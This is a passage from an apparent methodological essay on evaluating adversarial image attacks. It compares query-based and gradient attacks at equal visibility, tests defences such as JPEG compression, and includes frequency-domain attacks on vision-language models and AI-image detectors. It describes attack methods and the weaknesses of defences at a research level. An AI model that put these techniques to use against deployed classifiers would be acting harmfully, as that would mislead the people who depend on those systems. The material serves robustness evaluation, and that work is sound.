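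Guo and colleagues found that low frequencies have a large practical benefit in attacks that can only submit images to a classifier and read its outputs. They modified the boundary attack, which starts with a noise image that the classifier mislabels and moves it step by step towards the original photograph. After each random step, the attack checks the classifier's label and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong. The modified version restricts the random steps to low frequencies.

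They also modified an attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates a gradient from the classifier's scores and uses it to push the classifier toward a chosen wrong label. Both attacks targeted an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack | What the comparison held equal | Queries, unrestricted | Queries, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, median | L2 norm of 12.27 | 4,020 | 1,128 |
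| Boundary attack, mean | Average L2 norm of 6.98 | 14,217 | 2,926 |
| NES, median | L-infinity limit of 0.03 | 22,389 | 12,444 |

All of these comparisons fix a norm on the 0-to-1 scale rather than visibility. The norm of 12.27 equals 3,129 on the 0-to-255 scale, a typical change of 8 grey levels. That exceeds the L2 limit of 2,400 at which people in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues called half the pairs different. Many of the images that Guo and colleagues counted as successes may therefore have been visibly altered, with or without the frequency restriction.

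Part of the boundary attack's reduction in queries may come from a change other than the restriction to low frequencies. The original attack uses two queries per step, one after adding noise and one after moving closer to the photograph. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the noise in their low-frequency version, which halved the number of queries per step. If the unrestricted attack could do the same without losing speed, its median would fall to about 2,010 queries, and the reduction would shrink from a factor of 3.6 to 1.8. The reduction for NES, where they made no such change, was also a factor of 1.8. However, the medians leave out failed runs, which probably understates the reduction by making the slower attack look faster than it is.

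We can roughly estimate how much more visible a low-frequency perturbation can be before the attack loses its query saving. Suppose that, at equal L2 norm, a low-frequency perturbation is k times as visible as an unrestricted one. To be equally hard to see, its norm must be 1/k of the other's, which takes more queries. Reducing the norm from 12.27 to 6.98, a factor of 1.76, multiplied the low-frequency attack's queries by about 2.6. If the same trend continued, the low-frequency attack would need as many queries as the unrestricted attack when k is about 2.1.

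This estimate compares a median with a mean. A few slow runs can raise a mean well above the median, so the true break-even value may be higher. If half of the original saving came from the shortcut, the frequency restriction itself breaks even at a k of only about 1.4.

To find k, we use a mask that keeps the lowest eighth of the coefficients along each axis, which is one of the settings the attack could choose. We assume that each perturbation spreads its energy evenly over the coefficients it may use, and we apply the threshold curve that stays flat at low frequencies.

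| Viewing distance | k, combining coefficients with an exponent of 2 | k, with an exponent of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 60 cm | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 120 cm | 2.9 | 5.6 |

With an exponent of 2, the modified attack keeps most of its query savings at 30 cm and some at 60 cm, but by 120 cm it needs more queries than the original. With an exponent of 4, it saves no queries at any distance, because the low-frequency perturbation concentrates the same energy in one sixty-fourth as many coefficients. Other threshold curves would change these results, especially at close range, where some models predict that low-frequency patterns are hard to see.

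The calculation shows that a reported fourfold saving is compatible with no saving at equal visibility, and that a modest difference in how people combine faint patterns is enough to change the answer. It can't settle whether a saving remains, but an experimenter could replace the estimate with data by storing the images from both attacks at regular query counts and calculating S(v, Q).

An attacker with full access to the classifier does not need to reduce the number of queries, so restricting the perturbation to low frequencies is mostly a disadvantage. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used a gradient attack that minimises the perturbation. With the mask of one eighth, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as without the mask, making the L2 norm about 1.6 times as large. At 60 cm and with an exponent of 2, the restricted perturbation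 would be about 2.5 times as visible as the unrestricted one. A mask of one thirty-second cut the success rate to 56%.

### Failures that standard attacks miss

Even if low-frequency attacks are easier to see than their norms suggest, leaving them out of a benchmark can make a defence look better than it is. Guo and colleagues protected the ResNet-50 by compressing each image as a JPEG, or by reducing its colour values to 3 bits, before classifying it. The unrestricted boundary attack made no progress against either defence in 30,000 queries, but the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001, the study's usual criterion for success.

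The same thing happened with the noise remover that won the 2017 competition. In these cases, the defences removed fine noise but let smooth changes through, and low-frequency attacks exposed this weakness. The weakness exists however visible the perturbation is, though visibility affects how an attacker could exploit it.

A defence that resists norm-bounded attacks can still fail against other attacks. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, using L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and ACE, an attack that shifts colours smoothly across the whole image. One defence, RAMP, kept 25.5% accuracy under the L-infinity attack but only 2.9% under ACE. Another, MNG, kept 4.7% under the L-infinity attack and 30.3% under ACE. Ranking the two by L-infinity accuracy would put RAMP first, even though MNG is much more accurate under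 ACE's colour shifts.

The colour attacks in this study have no explicit bound, so we can't tell from the 2.9% how many failures involve changes people would miss. Xie and colleagues reduced the step sizes of these attacks to a tenth on another dataset to keep the images plausible, which suggests that visibility was a concern. Plotting accuracy against visibility as ACE becomes stronger would separate subtle failures from obvious ones. Until someone does this, the result shows that L-infinity accuracy doesn't reveal a weakness, but not that attackers can exploit the weakness unnoticed.

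### What benchmarks and recent papers report

RobustBench, a widely used benchmark, ranks hardened classifiers mainly by their accuracy under norm-bounded attacks. Researchers usually measure that accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that search an L2 or L-infinity ball. The result shows how often these attacks can find a wrong label within the ball. It doesn't measure visibility or cover changes outside the ball. Readers misinterpret it if they treat the ball as the set of changes that people can't see.

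Recent frequency-based attacks are harder to compare because their budgets have different shapes. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) limits a perturbation with a weighted norm based on Gabor patterns, which are small patches of ripple, each with a particular position and frequency. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, whereas the paper's two baselines, AutoAttack and F-PGD, search an L-infinity cube. To make the comparison fair, the paper gives the ellipsoid the same volume as the cube.

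Equal volume doesn't imply equal visibility. If we double an ellipsoid's length along half its axes and halve it along the rest, its volume stays the same, whether the longer axes are the patterns people see best or the ones they see worst. Kouni and colleagues derive their weights from the overlap between Gabor patterns rather than from human thresholds, so the weights don't solve this problem.

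The results differ greatly. The table shows how often perturbations made on one ImageNet classifier fooled another, averaged over pairs of classifiers. For the baselines, the lower budget corresponds to 4/255 and the higher to 8/255.

| Attack | Undefended, lower budget | Undefended, higher budget | RobustBench models, lower budget | RobustBench models, higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor-based attack | 74.5% | 75.4% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
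| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 44.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| F-PGD | 32.8% | 42.7% | 32.1% | 39.7% |

Doubling the budget added about 10 percentage points to AutoAttack's success rates and less than 1 point to those of the Gabor-based attack, which had apparently levelled off before the lowest budget in the comparison. At that budget, the Gabor-based attack's perturbations may already be large in the directions that affect the model's output, or the attack may reach its limit with very small perturbations. Testing smaller budgets and measuring visibility at each would show which explanation is right.

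Kouni and colleagues assess visual quality with SSIM scores for example images, and their attack scores best. SSIM is a weak basis for comparing frequency bands. The ImageNet examples also use the higher budget, so we can't match them to the success rates at the lower budget.

F-PGD filters the gradient to the chosen band, then keeps only the sign of each value and clips the result. Zhang and colleagues show that taking the sign and clipping both leak energy into other bands, so a perturbation labelled "high-frequency" may contain smooth components that people can see. They also built a version without those two steps, which keeps the perturbation in its band, and found it more noticeable than standard F-PGD at low frequencies. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the second version fixes the average change per step and allows higher peaks. Visibility measurements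 should use the final image, whatever band the attack targets.

Several other recent papers carry out parts of the equal-visibility procedure. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports the average perceptual distance (LPIPS) at each budget: 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It does not describe any of these perturbations as imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tests four budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and checks the norms of the final images. It reports LPIPS and SSIM at its main budget of 8/255 and notes that some perturbations at that budget are visible on close inspection.

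*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) goes further and plots detector performance against image distance. The plot also includes JPEG compression, blur and noise, so readers can compare the attack with ordinary damage. At the same budget, two versions of the attack both made the detector worse than guessing, but one had an LPIPS of about 0.24 and the other about 0.38. SSIM was around 0.96 for both, so reporting only the budget or only SSIM would have hidden the difference.

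The plot uses LPIPS to measure visibility. JPEG images had lower LPIPS values despite significant artefacts, so equal LPIPS doesn't guarantee equal visibility.

For query-based attacks, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) plots success against the number of queries and counts only images that meet strict SSIM and LPIPS limits. This measure is close to S(v, Q), but it uses image-similarity scores instead of a visibility model. In one test on a vision transformer, CGBA-H had the smallest L2 norm of the attacks but a larger perceptual distance than the paper's own method, with an average LPIPS of 0.022 compared with 0.010.

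Studies like these could report a frequency-weighted norm with little extra work, since the original and attacked images are already available for every budget or query count. The norm also requires a viewing distance and a description of the screen. A human test takes more work, but it can be limited to the few budgets where the curves of two attacks cross or nearly touch, because that is where an error in the visibility model could change which attack looks stronger.

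## Deciding whether visibility matters for a given system

Comparing attacks at equal visibility makes sense only if somebody looks at the images. Sen and colleagues point out that the usual requirement that perturbations be small assumes an "inspector" who removes suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none gave evidence that the norm matches what an inspector would see. Many systems have no inspector, so an evaluator should find out who, if anyone, looks at the images before choosing a perturbation budget.

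### The dispute over imperceptibility

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but the attack can usually succeed without it. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

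They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier makes a mistake. Hardening a classifier often makes this attack easier. In the ImageNet-100 tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, the classifier with ordinary training mislabelled 10.9% of unaltered photographs, and the one that best resisted all five attacks mislabelled 27.4%. An attacker with enough suitable photographs would need about nine attempts on average to fool the first classifier and fewer than four to fool the second.

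Ali Borji goes further in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* He sees "no point in assuming imperceptibility", because nobody can police every input to a system that runs at scale. A face-verification service that handles millions of images would lose its purpose if a person had to check each one. He proposes that an altered image x′ should count as adversarial if

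g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x),

where x is the original, f is the classifier and g gives the true label. The definition says nothing about visibility.

The practical difficulty is finding g(x′), because an attack can produce thousands of altered images and someone would have to label each one. The case for requiring imperceptible changes is that it avoids this work. If nobody can see the change, the altered image keeps the original's label, and any new answer from the classifier is a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation and regard it as a way to test classifiers on new inputs, not as a description of real attackers.

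This guarantee depends on the change being invisible, and a norm only approximates visibility. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) includes a picture of a 6 that becomes a 5 when one pixel changes, although the L2 change is less than 1%. A single pixel can do this only if its value changes a lot, so a small L-infinity limit would exclude the example. On an ordinary-sized photograph, a change within a limit of 8/255 is very unlikely to turn one object into another, so the guarantee probably holds for most benchmarks.

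However, a classifier can pass such a benchmark and still fail on obvious, harmless changes. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a defence for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only background pixels, leaving the digits easy to read. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six queries.

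Robustness to imperceptible perturbations is a reasonable first requirement for a classifier, but most attackers aren't limited to changes that people can't see. At 16/255, smooth perturbations are easier to see than fine ones. That difference matters when someone claims that an attack would go unnoticed, but not when the budget is only meant to preserve the label, as long as the picture still shows the same thing.

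### Four questions for the evaluator

1. Does anyone see the image in time to stop the system's action or undo it? If not, go to question 4.
2. Does that person have the original for comparison? If so, the attacker has to make the two images hard to tell apart.
3. If there is no original, would the person stop an image because it looks odd? If so, the attacker has to avoid suspicion. If not, the person's presence places no limit on visibility.
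4. Does the altered image still show the same thing? This question applies to every system, because a new label may be correct if the object has changed.

Two cases that Gilmer and colleagues discuss show why the first question includes undoing the result. An altered cheque might fool the machine that reads it, but the bank can reverse the payment after a teller looks at the image. A driver who makes a camera misread a licence plate may only ensure that a person reviews the photograph.

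| Who sees the image | Limit on the attack | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The largest change that preserves the content | People name what the altered image shows |
| A moderator with the altered image only | The largest change that looks no odder than ordinary uploads | People rate single images, some real and some altered |
| An analyst with both versions | A frequency-weighted budget, at the most revealing magnification | Forced choice beside the original, with ample time and zoom |

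### An upload filter with no viewer

Suppose a social network automatically blocks intimate pictures posted to harass someone. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to show that the attacker needs the victim to remain recognisable but has no reason to hide the editing. Either a norm budget or a visibility budget would leave out most of what this attacker can do.

The evaluator should increase the strength of each attack until people begin to misidentify the content. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest testing the classifier on some types of content-preserving change that it was not trained on. This shows whether a defence works against changes that its designers did not anticipate.

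The human test can follow *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), in which three workers chose a label for each of 4,800 adversarial images and the majority vote was correct for 99.2% of them. In a separate test, workers judged whether images were real or fake. They called 74.3% of the images from one attack real and 70.8% of those from another, compared with 74.7% of unperturbed images from the same image generator. For an upload filter, only the labelling test is needed, since it measures whether people can still recognise what an image shows.

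Low-frequency attacks are most useful here. Their advantage of needing fewer queries may disappear when visibility is held equal, but this attacker can accept a more visible perturbation. Needing fewer queries also matters more if the site bans people after a few rejected uploads.

A program might check whether images look odd even if no person views them. In *SCOOTER*, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from four of six attacks. If the system includes such a check, the evaluator should run it on the altered images.

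### A moderator who sees only the altered image

Whether it matters that an image looks odd depends on the moderators' instructions. If they are told to remove only prohibited content, strange colours won't get an image rejected, and the limit is the same as for the unwatched filter. If they also reject images that look manipulated, the attacker has to make the image pass as an ordinary upload.

The *SCOOTER* design fits this second situation. Each participant rates 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and also completes six attention checks. The program picks the images at random, so people see most altered images without their originals. About 50 participants give a stable average. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, 50 sessions of 18 minutes cost £135 for each attack setting, plus platform fees and payments to people who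 fail the checks.

The altered images have to be rated as highly as real photographs from the same source, whose ratings may be far from perfect. Real photographs averaged only 0.92 in the study's first experiment. An evaluator should compare the altered images with real uploads from the system in question, because grain that looks suspicious in a studio portrait may be normal in a phone picture taken at night.

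The evaluator has to find the limit by running the attack at several strengths. The limit is the greatest strength at which the altered images' average rating stays within the study's tolerance of 0.2 points.

Real moderators would probably catch fewer altered images than the participants did. The participants were told about filters and recolouring beforehand, and half of the images they rated for realism were altered. They also took a colour-vision test, which 46 of the 322 people invited to the three experiments on colour attacks failed, although the recruitment platform had already excluded anyone who reported being colour-blind. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* came closer to the pace of moderation by showing each image for two seconds before asking for a score.

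### Whether smooth changes pass as lighting

A viewer who doesn't have the original for comparison might mistake a smooth perturbation for uneven lighting or a colour cast, while fine noise might look like a fault in the image. The evidence for each of these claims is weak.

Bhattad and colleagues provide the best support for the first half. Workers picked their smoothly recoloured images as the realistic ones almost half the time. But *SCOOTER* tested the same attack on single images, and the results did not pass as real. Neither did images from a simpler attack that shifts hue and saturation, or from another that recolours regions using colours typical of real scenes.

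The methods differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. *SCOOTER* attacked a classifier hardened against L-infinity changes of 4/255, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. Its participants also knew to look for recolouring. An attack can also fail *SCOOTER*'s test because its images look somewhat less real on average, even if people mistake many of them for real.

Changes in lightness have limits too. *ALA* (2022), which presents an attack that alters lightness, reports that its unrestricted images looked quite unnatural, mainly because of overexposure, underexposure and excessive saturation. Restricting the range and distribution of lightness improved them. This is the paper's own judgement, but it suggests that a lighting change looks natural only if a camera could plausibly have produced it.

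Judgements about visibility need testing on other people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) collected ratings of how natural attacks looked in simulated driving scenes, including two attacks that their designers had presented as more natural than others. The attack rated most natural averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for clean images.

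A low-frequency mask doesn't make a perturbation look like lighting. With n = 32, the mask allows up to 16 alternations of light and dark across the picture, and the colour channels can vary independently. A lamp or a shadow usually produces a much simpler pattern, and a colour cast shifts the whole picture in one direction. Only the lowest few coefficients closely resemble lighting or a colour cast, and they seem to be of little use in an attack. F-PGD did little damage to an undefended ImageNet classifier when limited to frequencies up to 2 cycles per image.

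The surveys of single images disagree about how visible fine noise is. At 8/255, participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study, who had seen examples of the noise, spotted most perturbed images, but those in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* spotted only about a quarter. *Learning to Predict Image-based Rendering Artifacts* (2018) states, as background rather than a finding, that graphics experts easily spot rendering noise because they know what natural images look like. An untrained moderator may not have that skill.

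The idea that smooth perturbations arouse less suspicion than fine ones is therefore conjecture. A direct test would use smooth and fine perturbations that people detect equally often when the altered image is beside the original. Other people would then rate how real the altered images look, seeing them one at a time. Higher ratings for the smooth ones would support the conjecture. The result may well depend on the photographs, since noise is common in dim pictures and a colour cast is easier to accept indoors than on a familiar face in daylight.

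### An analyst with both versions

An analyst who has the original image can compare it with the perturbed one, and a frequency-weighted budget is meant to predict the result of that comparison. The main uncertainty is how closely the analyst looks. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) showed people 240 pairs, including catch trials, for five seconds each and asked whether the two images were identical. *SSTA* (2023) gave participants 100 seconds per image, with the clean version on the left, and let them zoom freely. The second procedure is closer to a careful investigation, but it had only about 20 participants. A forced-choice design would improve either test.

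Zooming changes which perturbation is easier to see. On the 33-pixels-per-degree screen, fourfold magnification moves the finest ripple from 16.5 to about 4 cycles per degree, near the eye's peak sensitivity. It moves the ripple at the edge of the n = 32 mask from 1.8 to 0.4 cycles per degree, further below that peak. A fine perturbation that is invisible at normal size may therefore become obvious, while a smooth one may be easiest to see when the whole picture is on screen. The evaluator should calculate the weighted norm at several magnifications and use the highest value.

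An analyst can also subtract one file from the other. If both files are lossless, this reveals every changed pixel, whatever the perturbation's frequency. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) shows that errors in computer-generated video frames became much more noticeable when software amplified them, particularly beside the true image.

An analyst who has the original image can subtract it from the attacked one and find the perturbation, however faint it is. The attack can then escape notice only if the difference looks innocent, as it might if someone had resaved the image as a JPEG. JPEG compression mostly alters fine detail, so broad blotches in the difference image would probably look more suspicious than fine grain. An evaluator can test this by mixing attacked images with recompressed ones and asking analysts to tell them apart.

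### Checking a claim of imperceptibility

*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) describes its changes as imperceptible and its attack conditions as realistic. It adds noise to a middle band of frequencies to alter a model's captions, and to a high band to alter its judgement of whether an image is real. The effects vary widely. The larger BLIP-2 model classified 78% of photographs from one collection as real before the attack and 23% afterwards. On another collection, the figure for the study's main model only fell from 91.6% to 91.0%.

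The study reports no test with observers. Its only evidence that people can't see the noise is example images, including some details at 600% magnification. Magnification is a sensible check for the high band because it moves the noise closer to the frequencies the eye sees best. It is less useful for the middle band. If the study's frequency scale ends at 0.5 cycles per pixel, magnification lowers that band from about 8 cycles per degree to 1.4, where people may see it no better than before.

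A few examples also can't represent every image size in the study. The noise added to each Fourier coefficient has a standard deviation proportional to the number of pixels, so with the usual scaling of the transform, the typical pixel change is proportional to the image's width. Pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide would typically change 32 times as much as those in an image 32 pixels wide.

The study excluded low frequencies because the changes were perceptible, but its scenarios may not require such a strict limit. Someone who asks a model whether a picture is real usually has no original to compare it with, so the moderator's test would apply. A person who relies on automatic captions because they can't see the image would not notice a colour cast. In both situations, a low-frequency attack could succeed even if the change would be visible beside the original.
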